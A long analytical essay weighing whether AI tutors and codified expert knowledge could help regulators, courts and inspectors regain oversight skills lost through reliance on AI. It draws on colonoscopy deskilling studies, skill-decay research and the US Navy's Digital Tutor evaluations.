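# Whether AI tutoring and codified knowledge could speed the relearning of lost oversight skills

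## The claim that AI could restore the skills its use has eroded

Banking supervisors, drug regulators, courts and other oversight bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, mostly to search, summarise and draft documents. People tend to get worse at work they stop doing, and newcomers who never do it may never learn it, so a body that relies on AI for long enough may end up with staff who can no longer do the work without it. One hopeful reply is that AI could also repair this damage, by tutoring staff back to competence faster than years of apprenticeship did and by helping to turn what experienced colleagues know into material others can learn from.

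In early March 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, after President Trump had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The order applied to the department's Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose scientists review applications for new medicines. The FDA had offered Claude through its own AI platform, Elsa, since the previous summer. According to the FDA's internal data, more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily. At the launch, RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quoted FDA Commissioner Marty Makary relaying one reviewer's remark that a job of two to three days now took six minutes. *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, a NOTUS article, quotes an FDA employee who said there was "no substitute" for the model in serious scientific work and that losing it would wipe out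 18 months of effort.

That effort had gone into teaching reviewers to write prompts. The employee was worried about skill with the tool, and nobody had to go back to reviewing by hand. A department spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini stayed available, and Elsa was to switch to Gemini. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a judge later barred the administration from enforcing its measures against Anthropic. The episode therefore doesn't show how well the reviewers would have coped without any AI. The FDA's chief AI officer has said in an agency announcement that Elsa will soon be the main way into the agency's systems and data, which will make that question harder to avoid.

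### Losing a skill and rebuilding it

Oversight skill is the ability to find, interpret and judge faults in the conduct of a firm, an agency or an AI system without relying on that firm, agency or system. The definition allows tools, so a bank examiner who uses a spreadsheet, or even a second AI system, still has the skill as long as the verdict does not depend on what is being examined.

A body can lose this skill in two ways. Atrophy (also called deskilling) is the loss of a skill through disuse, as seems to have happened to some doctors who had grown used to AI help in colonoscopy. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, make the same distinction for medical trainees and add "mis-skilling", a flawed competence that is mistaken for real learning.

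Any plan to restore skills needs to distinguish people who have lost them from people who never learned them. An examiner with twenty years of practice who has spent the last five approving AI drafts has skills to restore. A colleague who joined three years ago and has only ever approved drafts would be learning those skills for the first time. As experienced examiners retire, the problem shifts from atrophy to never-skilling, even if the AI tool doesn't change.

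The usual reason for wanting an overseer who can do the work is that someone has to notice when the AI does it badly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising, and the system has taken over the practice. A better system gets more of the work, so its human reviewer has less first-hand command of the task and is less likely to catch the remaining errors. Competence also matters legally, because European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators have made clear that a token human review does not satisfy it. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the data behind it.

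The same need arises when inspectors use AI to oversee a company rather than overseeing AI itself. In his speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Pedro Machado (2025), a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, warned that banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors while supervisors use AI to review it, so AI may end up assessing AI while the real risks go unseen. He proposed sampling raw data, comparing the bank's account with independent indicators, and questioning anything that looks too neat. Each check requires someone who knows what untidy, honest data look like.

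Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and for some work a second AI from another supplier could do the checking. A reader can look up a citation without being able to write the brief that contains it. But much of oversight involves questions with no known correct answer to check against. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the British government's impact assessments, reported that AI could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's method but could not assess whether its assumptions were defensible in the actual policy context. It added that this holds "at least for now", and AI has improved a good deal since. But when two capable systems disagree about such an assumption, somebody must still decide between them, and the ability to follow an argument is not quite enough to do that.

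Rebuild time is the time from the decision to restore a lost capability until the body can again do the work reliably. Its length matters first because faults go undetected in the meantime. In an invented example, an inspectorate clears 2,000 files a year with an AI tool. The tool wrongly passes 20 of them, and a practised inspector would have caught ten of those. If the inspectorate regains no skill until the rebuild ends, it misses ten such faults in a one-year rebuild and fifty in a five-year one.

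Recovery would take longer than the retraining itself, because retraining starts only when somebody decides to act. *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, an essay by public policy students at LSE, points out that people can stay confident while their skill declines, so the gap shows only when they need the skill. Faster teaching does not shorten the years before that happens.

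A long rebuild also makes dependence hard to reverse. If a body needs five years to learn to work without its tool, it cannot stop using the tool as soon as it finds a fault or the supplier triples the price. It has to keep using a system it distrusts or let a backlog build up. Moritz von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes a similar problem in which regulators who cannot evaluate claims independently come to depend on the industry they oversee. He argues that borrowed expertise can make this worse if the regulator doesn't build its own capacity in the meantime.

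The World Economic Forum article recommends that organisations require regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. This practice takes staff time every year, whether or not a crisis comes. If AI could rebuild lost skills in a few months, an organisation might reasonably cut some of this practice and retrain people when necessary. But an organisation that did so on a mistaken belief in AI retraining could be left without skilled staff in a crisis.

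### What the claim requires

Whether AI could restore these skills depends largely on what kind of system does the teaching. An AI tutor sets problems, diagnoses errors and gives hints so that the learner can later work alone, while an answer-giving assistant supplies the solution on request. Elsa, as the FDA described it at its launch, was an assistant that summarised reports of side effects, compared drug labels and wrote code. The same underlying model can do either job, depending on how its builders set it up. The six-minute review was a success for an assistant because the user performed well with its help, but a tutor's success is measured by how well the learner performs later without it.

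The most direct proposal to use such a tutor in an oversight body comes from Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 was Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the US regulator of national banks. In *The Dojo*, published under the name mhsu2112, Hsu asks whether AI simulators could give junior examiners years of on-the-job learning in much less time. His example is examining a bank's value-at-risk model, which estimates how much the bank could lose on its trading positions over a given period, excluding rare extremes. Hsu had studied the subject in graduate school, but says he learned far more from several years of questioning risk managers, reading real risk reports and working under an experienced boss.

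His simulator, which AI wrote in half a day, tries to imitate those years. The learner reads about an invented bank, picks out the weaknesses of its model from a list of plausible options, gets feedback from a curt but knowledgeable boss, and then interviews a head of market risk who keeps her cards close to her chest. Hsu calls it an early experiment and reports no trial with examiners. It makes a useful example all the same, because the hope behind it breaks down into five premises:

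1. Tutoring can greatly speed the learning of expert skill.
2. The learner can afterwards work unaided.
3. Experts, or AI systems working from what experts did, can codify the knowledge that the work needs, which means turning it into a form that people can store and pass on without the expert.
4. The learner's judgement ends up independent of the AI under oversight.
5. Learning time is a large part of rebuild time.

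The premise that AI could speed up relearning seems plausible. A working examiner may wait months to meet another evasive risk manager, while a simulator can provide one every afternoon, with feedback on how the learner handled the conversation. Experiments are needed to test whether a session with a simulated manager teaches as much as one with a real manager.

Even if learners improve quickly, they may only be getting better at working with help. During the interview in Hsu's simulator, a note from the boss appears in the corner of the screen with advice to watch for what the manager avoids discussing. A learner who spots the evasion with that note in view has not shown that she would spot it at a real bank, where no note appears. Only a test given after the AI help is removed can show whether she could.

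The premise about codification concerns what there is to teach. The models that built Hsu's simulators could look up examination procedures by themselves because regulators had already written them down. But in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, Hsu argues that much of what makes an agency work is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Experienced staff know which data sources to treat with caution, and they can tell when a process is going off track rather than adapting sensibly to new information. Hsu wants insiders who have this knowledge to build it into an agency's AI systems. If they cannot, an AI tutor will teach examiners the written procedures but not the tacit knowledge.

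Independence of judgement is a stricter demand than working alone. A person may need no help whatever and still repeat a mistake she learned from an AI system, an inherited error, and she will be worst placed to catch that mistake when the system makes it. The worry is sharpest where the tutor and the system under oversight share a model. Hsu's simulator runs on Anthropic's models, and banks may well use those too. (The conference OSFF London 2026 lists Hsu as a policy advisor to Anthropic, among other roles.)

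The last premise concerns what rebuilding a lost capability may require besides learning. An organization may also have to find money, hire people, arrange access to data and rewrite its procedures. If learning takes up a third of the rebuilding time, even instant learning would shorten the rebuild by only a third.

The full claim requires all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. This calculation is too crude to take literally, because the premises can be partly true and can hold for one skill but not another. An agency might quickly rebuild the ability to check a model's documentation but take far longer to rebuild the ability to tell when a manager is hiding something. Still, the calculation shows why good evidence for the first premise, where enthusiasm for AI tutors tends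 to concentrate, is not enough to establish the conclusion.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Few people assert all five premises at once. The first comes from tutoring researchers. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor far outperformed those in ordinary classes. Many have since looked to software for a cheap way to give everyone such a tutor, and education providers such as Khan Academy now offer tutors built on language models for this purpose. Some writers on knowledge management support the premise about codification. The best known of them, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, argued in the 1990s that companies create knowledge partly by turning skilled people's tacit knowledge into explicit concepts that others can use.

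Public bodies have taken up codified knowledge more readily than AI tutoring. *Starting with the basics* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements survey of financial authorities, found that knowledge management was one of the three main uses of generative AI in supervision, though most of the tools already in service did simpler document processing. The Regulatory Policy Committee is considering whether to train a system on its past opinions, hoping the system would learn the standards the Committee applies in practice as well as its written guidance. The Committee acknowledges that the system might only reproduce the house style more convincingly. It has also considered letting government analysts get AI feedback on drafts before submitting them, which is fairly close to tutoring, but is unsure whether this would improve their analysis or teach them to game the system.

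Fear of losing skills is easier to find among regulators and courts than hope of regaining them through AI. Machado spoke of a "real risk of deskilling", in which people first accept AI output without challenge and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. He proposes training, shared practice among colleagues and a culture of mutual challenge to prevent this loss, but does not suggest that AI could reverse it.

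Judges have raised similar concerns. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. One judge feared both never-skilling and atrophy, worrying that quite junior colleagues who use AI to generate model answers neither acquire nor practise the skills they need to engage critically with its output. Another thought that judges would stop going to the source documents, where browsing turns up details that do not fit. The benefits the judges saw in AI included consistency and less tedium, but not teaching. Twelve people are too few to represent a judiciary, but Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, also names "cognitive deskilling" among the deeper risks of AI in courts.

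These doubters mostly dispute whether skills will survive and say little about how fast they might return. Two other objections address the claim more directly. Some philosophers and researchers who study expertise hold that practical judgement is hard to codify, because experts respond to features of a case that they could not list if asked. Von Knebel's argument about borrowed expertise concerns industry, but it also applies to a tutor built on the same model as the system being overseen. The pupil may gain knowledge but still depend on the model it came from.

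Little research exists to support either side. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some work, and psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere, but the people who build AI systems have evidently paid the subject little attention. According to the students at LSE, central banks, regulators and government departments have frameworks that define the skills their staff should have, but few appear to monitor whether those skills are decaying. Without that monitoring, an agency could not tell how much its staff had forgotten or how much they had never learned.

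## What disuse destroys and why relearning can be faster

Colonoscopy clinics track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. Most oversight bodies lack this kind of record. Many clinics also use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, so researchers can check whether doctors who have worked with it find fewer adenomas when it is off.

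### Doctors with and without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system in late 2021. In the later period, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, across 1,443 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

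Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that hurried or tired doctors might find fewer adenomas regardless of any effect from AI. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspected that the patients before and after differed in ways the statistical adjustment had missed. She also pointed out that the paper doesn't report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the instrument out.

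Budzyń and colleagues concede most of this. They add that rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In reply to letters about the paper, they called it hypothesis-generating.

One of the study's secondary figures is hard to interpret. On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months before. Perhaps their vigilance had dropped so far that the AI only partly made up for it. But the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had less time for each of them.

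Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of skill. In one of the published letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with a reliable detector spend less effort on scanning and more on judging which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland (0.062 before, 0.063 after), which fits their account, but these growths are so rare that a study of this size could miss a real fall.

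A much longer study than the Polish one found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

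A later letter to that journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese data found larger adenomas more often without the AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. This harm would occur while the AI is in use, so it doesn't bear directly on lost skill, but it does suggest that the total number of findings can hold steady while doctors miss more of the serious ones. An inspectorate that tracked only how many faults its staff found could overlook the same problem.

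*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens after AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for patient mix, the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal, again with no significant change. Considerable uncertainty remains, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

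Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result and the Polish one can be reconciled if AI lowers a doctor's vigilance only while it is available. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, because that centre also had AI in some rooms and not in others, and detection there did not fall.

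*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, counts the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. That study is observational and its results have many competing explanations, so it makes deskilling plausible for experienced doctors but doesn't establish it.

The colonoscopy studies also understate the problem oversight bodies may face, because the doctors never stopped practising. They steered the instrument and watched the screen in every examination, while the AI checked the same images. An examiner who only approves AI drafts has given up much more of the work, so research on people who stopped doing a task altogether is a better guide to her case.

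### How fast an unused skill fades

Psychologists have studied such breaks since the early twentieth century, usually by teaching people a task, keeping them away from it and testing them again. Reviewers express the loss as *d*, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1 means the average person after the break scores lower than about five in six people did before it.

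The best-known review, published by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, covers 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) summarises its findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Skill losses grew from *d* = −0.01 within a day of training to *d* = −1.40 after more than a year without practice. They were larger for accuracy (−1.02) than for speed (−0.33), and larger on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. These findings are discouraging for oversight, which is mostly cognitive work and in which missing a fault is usually worse than finding it slowly.

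However, the figure for gaps of more than a year is based on only three results, 2% of the total, covering 275 people. Tatel's own table of the review gives −1.27 for them. When Tatel applied the same method to studies from the same era, but only those of skills with a physical component, the average loss of accuracy after more than a year was −2.51. It seems safe to say that long disuse causes large losses, but not to put a precise number on them.

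*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) analyzed 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These estimates cover only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, and not skills like questioning a risk manager. People in such experiments have also usually learned the task recently, and a skill practiced for twenty years may fade more slowly. An agency could reasonably conclude that a year without practice is long enough to worry about, but it shouldn't use the monthly rates to plan refresher courses for examiners.

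Tatel and Ackerman also warn that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. Someone who attempts a task ten times after a long break has practised nine times before the last attempt, so her average over all ten will make the loss look smaller than it was. Complex tasks are especially prone to this because a fair test of them takes longer and gives people more time to relearn.

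The Norwegian study may have this problem. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies after losing access to the AI, and the results pool all of them. If a doctor had got worse but recovered within the first twenty examinations, the overall figure would barely show it. An oversight body that wants to know what its staff have lost should look at the first file they handle unaided rather than the month's average.

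### What is left after forgetting

The effect that spoils the test is good news for anyone who wants the skill back. If a few attempts restore most of it, much of the original learning must have survived. Psychologists measure this with savings, the share of the original learning time that is spared when a person learns a forgotten skill again:

savings = (*L* − *R*) / *L*

Here *L* is the time a person first needed to reach a given standard, and *R* is the time she needs to reach it again after the break. If an examiner took 100 hours to learn to review a type of risk model, and five years later needs 60 hours to regain that standard, her savings are (100 − 60) / 100, or 40%. Savings of zero would mean that relearning took her as long as learning did the first time.

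The comparison is fair only if the teaching is the same both times, and an AI tutor would change the teaching. Suppose a tutor cuts the time a complete beginner needs from 100 hours to 70, and our examiner has the same 40% savings as before. She would then need 42 hours. Someone who compared that with her original 100 hours would report savings of 58% and might credit the tutor with all of it. But she would have needed only 60 hours without the tutor, so the tutor saved 18 of the 58 hours and her memory saved the rest. Any trial of AI retraining on former practitioners would need a comparison group who relearn by ordinary means.

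One theory of why anything survives years of disuse is that memories last but people lose access to them, and relearning restores that access. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for this theory, with two of the researchers as subjects. One of them, Richard Atkinson, had memorised lists of adjectives for his doctoral experiments in 1954. Sixty-seven years later he relearned some of the words in their old order and others in a scrambled order, without knowing about the difference. He got an average of 2.9 words right in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled one, and he had no sense that the words came from his dissertation. The researchers treat the result as only suggestive because it comes from one man and a handful of words.

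Denis Cousineau's case is closer to inspection work. In experiments in 1998 and 1999, he spent 74 one-hour sessions searching a screen for certain unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again after 22 years, his response times started at about the level of his twelfth original session and soon approached his old best. With a new set of shapes he had to learn the search afresh, although he did somewhat better than he had as a beginner. A returning examiner might likewise recover quickly on the kinds of file she used to handle but progress much more slowly on products and rules introduced after she stopped.

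Early psychologists also experimented on themselves, as Tatel recounts. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days brought him back to his old standard, his savings were 78%, counted in days. Hill tested his own typing 25 years after he had learned it and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. These men generally did worse at first after a break, but relearning took them less time than learning had.

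*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger group of 81 students, in 27 teams of three, who trained on a computer simulation of a rescue from a burning oil rig. Each student sometimes ran the whole rescue alone and sometimes took one of three roles in a team. Training took five hours over two days, and the students came back after an average of 73 days for a two-hour session. Scores had dropped from 141 points to 86 for solo work and from 279 to 211 for teams. Within two more rounds, both had passed their old level, at 162 and 299.

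The researchers do not calculate savings, but the hours allow a rough estimate. The students needed five hours to reach their original level and at most two to regain it, which gives savings of at least 60%. Some of the original five hours went on tutorials that nobody needed to repeat, and ten weeks is a short gap, so the figure is weak evidence of how much skill a bank examiner would keep after five years away.

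Teams that restarted by working together lost 93 points on average, while those whose members first did a round alone lost only 35. Working alone, each member had to play all three roles, which also refreshed their knowledge of what the others did. If this carries over to an inspection team, its members should each work through a whole case alone before they divide up a real one.

Relearning is not always quick, though. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the procedures for operating the guns. Still, the experiments generally suggest that people regain a skill faster than they first learned it, but how much faster is unknown for any skill that resembles oversight.

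### Who is left to relearn

An institution loses its savings when the people who once had the skill leave. Suppose an institution needs ten examiners, and the job takes 100 hours to learn and 60 to relearn. If all ten once did the work unaided, restoring the capability takes 600 hours of learning. If beginners have replaced five of them, it takes 800 hours, and the institution's savings drop from 40% to 20%. If beginners have replaced all ten, it needs the full 1,000 hours. With staff turnover of 10% a year, about half of the original ten would be gone after seven years, so the institution's savings would have fallen by about half even if those who stayed had forgotten nothing more.

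An agency's prospects therefore depend on whom it can call on. It is in the best position if it has **former practitioners who return** to the work, such as examiners who have spent years approving AI drafts, managers who once inspected, or recent retirees. The research on relearning applies to them directly and justifies some optimism, although laws and products will have changed in the meantime. None of the studies of disuse tested whether an AI tutor would speed up their relearning any further.

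An agency may instead have mostly **novices who learn beside remaining veterans**. The novices have no savings from earlier learning, because they have nothing to relearn. Veterans can still help them learn faster by choosing cases, correcting mistakes and recognising when someone is ready to work alone. But veterans who have relied on AI for years would have to regain their skill before they could teach it, and a few veterans can supervise only a limited number of beginners.

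Evidence from colonoscopy training suggests that this arrangement can work well. Pedersen and colleagues cite an American study in which trainees' detection rates rose after about 140 supervised examinations and later overtook those of the senior doctors. However, trainees in a clinic see many patients and learn from laboratory results which growths were adenomas, while a bank examiner sees far fewer cases and may never learn whether her judgement of a model was right.

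AI might help such novices learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six doctors. Researchers have tested how AI help affects learning in far larger groups of novices in schools.

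**Novices who have only records and AI** are in the hardest position. They never had the skill, so they have no savings, and the experiments on decay and relearning don't apply to them because all of those experiments studied people who once had the skill. Nobody is there to correct them or to notice when the tutor has taught them something wrong. Some observers have feared this situation for nuclear weapons design once the last experienced designers retire. Recovery would depend entirely on how well the tutor teaches and how much of the veterans' knowledge was recorded.

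An agency can sometimes avoid this position by borrowing people. A bank regulator with no practised examiners of its own could ask a foreign counterpart for two or three, or bring back people who left for the private sector. They would not know its files or its banks, but they could tell a good answer from a bad one. It is easier to start relearning while some of the agency's own veterans are still there, because they can relearn quickly and could teach others.

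## Tutors built from expert practice: the Navy's Digital Tutor and its predecessors

The strongest evidence that tutoring can greatly speed the learning of expert skill comes from the US Navy's Digital Tutor. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it to train information systems technicians, the sailors who keep a ship's computers and networks running. The learners were recruits who had never done the job, but the developers could still call on people who did it well. About 2,000 new sailors a year were already learning this job, yet technicians at sea each year referred some 5,000 problems they could not solve to civilian experts on shore.

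*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the developers built the tutor and how its graduates performed. Fletcher and Morrison worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre that independently evaluated the tutor.

### How the developers copied expert tutors

To decide what to teach, the developers read manuals and used a form of cognitive task analysis, watching and interviewing technicians whom colleagues regarded as experts. They looked for the problems and experiences that had taught these technicians the most over the years, so that a course could fit them into a few months.

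They then searched for human tutors who were recognised experts in one part of the subject, such as routers or operating systems, and good at one-to-one teaching. Candidates auditioned by tutoring a student for half an hour, and the developers picked 24. In 2009 these tutors taught a 16-week course to 15 sailors, almost entirely one to one, while the developers recorded the sessions. Finding the tutors and running their course used about half of the project's funding.

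An expert on each topic, usually the tutor who had taught it, went through the recordings with a software engineer and turned them into lessons and problems. The team built the software a piece at a time, tried each piece on students and revised it until it worked well enough.

A lesson began with some explanation, then gave the sailor a fault to repair on a network running the same software as the Navy's ships. The tutor tracked what she did and inferred which approach she was trying and what she had misunderstood. It then chose a question or a new problem to address the misunderstanding. Older teaching programs had relied on replies written in advance for every possible mistake. According to a research note from the Institute for Defense Analyses, writing them all proved impossible even for second-grade subtraction.

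The tutor rarely gave sailors answers or direct hints. It asked them why a step had or had not worked, questioned right answers as well as wrong ones, and let them find their own careless mistakes. Those who learned quickly got harder problems instead of finishing early. When the typed conversation went beyond what the software could handle, it called a human instructor. Sailors spent about six hours a day with the tutor and another two in a study hall with Navy instructors, and an expert often came in at the end of the week to answer the hardest questions. The results therefore reflect the combined work of the software and these people.

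### The final test

In March and April 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared three groups of twelve. One group had just finished the complete 16-week Digital Tutor course, and another had finished 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training. The third had done the job in the Fleet for an average of about nine years.

The main test was two and a half days of troubleshooting in teams of three. Technicians set up faults based on about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent to shore. Each team received a ticket describing a symptom, such as an officer getting no email, and had to find and repair the cause. Teams could use their notes and reference discs, but not the tutor. Examiners also interviewed each sailor and set a written test, a security exercise and a network design exercise.

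The table shows the main results. The figures for harmful changes (new faults that a team introduced and left in the system) come from *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012), an earlier draft on the same test.

| | Digital Tutor | Classroom | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| Attempts that left a harmful change | 14% | 33% | 41% |
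| Interview rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise, share of possible points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The Digital Tutor teams solved twice as many problems as the experienced sailors and three times as many as the classroom graduates. They were the only teams to attempt any of the five hardest problems, and they solved three. They had the highest average score in network design, but with only two teams per group, the overall differences were not statistically significant.

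Fletcher and Morrison put the troubleshooting advantage at 4.19 standard deviations over the Fleet teams and 7.98 over the classroom teams, but the 2012 draft gives 0.85 and 1.13 from the same scores. The draft divides the difference between groups by the variation in scores from problem to problem, while the later report divides it by the variation in total scores from team to team. A total over many problems varies much less than a score on a single problem, so the same advantage looks five to seven times as large in the later report. The share of problems solved is a safer guide than either figure. Neither figure shows how far a typical graduate stood above a typical sailor, because everyone did this troubleshooting in teams.

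Four earlier assessments tested different things, and their figures should not be mixed with those from 2012. The students in the two 2009 assessments had been taught almost entirely by human tutors. After the full 16 weeks, teams of these students scored 121 points in troubleshooting, compared with 89 for sailors with an average of 7.2 years' experience, but the difference was not statistically significant.

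The two assessments from 2010 tested unfinished versions of the software. After four weeks with it, students outscored the Navy's own instructors on a written test, 126 points to 96. After seven weeks, another group averaged 26.6 points in troubleshooting, against 5.7 for graduates of a 19-week classroom course. The troubleshooting comparison is in some ways more convincing than the famous one, because each side had 20 people, all working alone.

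The software also seems to have kept most of what the human tutors achieved. On the written questions both classes answered, the 2012 graduates averaged 158 points and the human-taught students of 2009 averaged 144, but the difference was not significant.

### How far to trust the result

Each group had only four teams, a very small sample, but the difference in troubleshooting was far too large to explain by chance. The finding on harmful changes is less certain. The draft counts each problem as a separate observation and reports a significant difference, but when Fletcher and Morrison counted teams instead, the overall difference among the three groups was no longer significant.

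The way the Navy chose participants probably did not favour the tutor. The classroom group was the first 12 students in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, so they were unlikely to be the weakest. Classroom students also did slightly better than the tutor's students on the armed forces' test of general ability. It is less clear how skilled the experienced sailors were, which matters because beating the best technicians in port would be a greater achievement than beating average ones. Fletcher and Morrison call them the people their shipmates turned to for help, while the draft describes them as representative of technicians with that much experience.

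The evaluators made the tests for this project, and some of the written questions came from the tutor's developer. Specialists from the Navy and the institute checked that all of them were relevant to the job, but a course and a test that share an author may still have more in common with each other than with work on a ship. The troubleshooting test is less affected by this problem because its faults came from real requests. Even there, recent students had an advantage over sailors who had specialised for years in one kind of system. *An analysis of personalized learning systems for Navy training and education settings* (Robbins, 2016), a master's thesis by a Navy commander, concludes for such reasons that the comparison with experienced sailors cannot show that the tutor produces the equivalent of ten years' experience. The comparison with classroom graduates is more reliable because they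 were just as fresh from training.

The students also took these tests within about a month of finishing the course. Because unused skills can fade quickly, a test a year later would have been valuable.

The tutor's graduates did worst in the security exercise because the developers had copied the original human-taught course, including its weak security teaching. The expert who was to teach security in that course had to return to his command soon after it began. His substitutes knew the subject less well and were less skilled as tutors, and much of the teaching turned into lectures. The human-taught students of 2009 scored below the experienced sailors on security, and so did the software's graduates three years later.

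For an oversight body, this is the most worrying result of the five assessments, because the security exercise looks most like an inspection. In troubleshooting, the team started from a ticket reporting a problem, but in the security exercise it had to search a system for violations that nobody had reported. The Fleet's lead was not statistically significant, and a better security tutor might have reversed it. So far, though, the assessments show that the Digital Tutor can teach people to trace a known problem to its cause, but not that it can teach them to notice an unknown one.

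### What graduates did later

The workplace evidence is less impressive than the test results. In 2016 the Navy's training command surveyed 58 graduates of a course built around the Digital Tutor, 59 graduates of the traditional course, and the supervisors of both groups. Robbins reports that the supervisors rated the traditional graduates significantly better on four of 33 important tasks and saw no significant difference on the rest. Their ratings averaged 3.3 for the traditional graduates and 2.9 for the Digital Tutor graduates. The graduates' ratings of themselves slightly favored the Digital Tutor group, 3.6 to 3.4.

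With 33 comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so this is weak evidence that the tutor's graduates were worse. Supervisors also knew which course each sailor had taken, and some may have distrusted the new one. But the supervisors noticed no advantage, and they should have if these graduates were better than colleagues with nine years' experience.

By then the tutor's course lasted 27 weeks, because the Navy had added nine weeks of its own material to an 18-week version of the software. The traditional course lasted 37 weeks. If graduates of the two courses were about equally good, the tutor had cut training time by roughly a quarter, which would be a useful saving but much smaller than the 2012 test seemed to show was possible.

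The Institute for Defense Analyses (2017) reports that 97 of the 100 military veterans who started an 18-week civilian version of the course finished it. The 86 who looked for work earned an average of $73,000 a year in their first jobs, about as much as technicians with three to five years' experience. Fletcher and Morrison add that few of them had worked in the field before. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this success was due to the tutor rather than the veterans' own drive or a strong job market. Still, employers with no stake in the experiment paid them experienced workers' wages.

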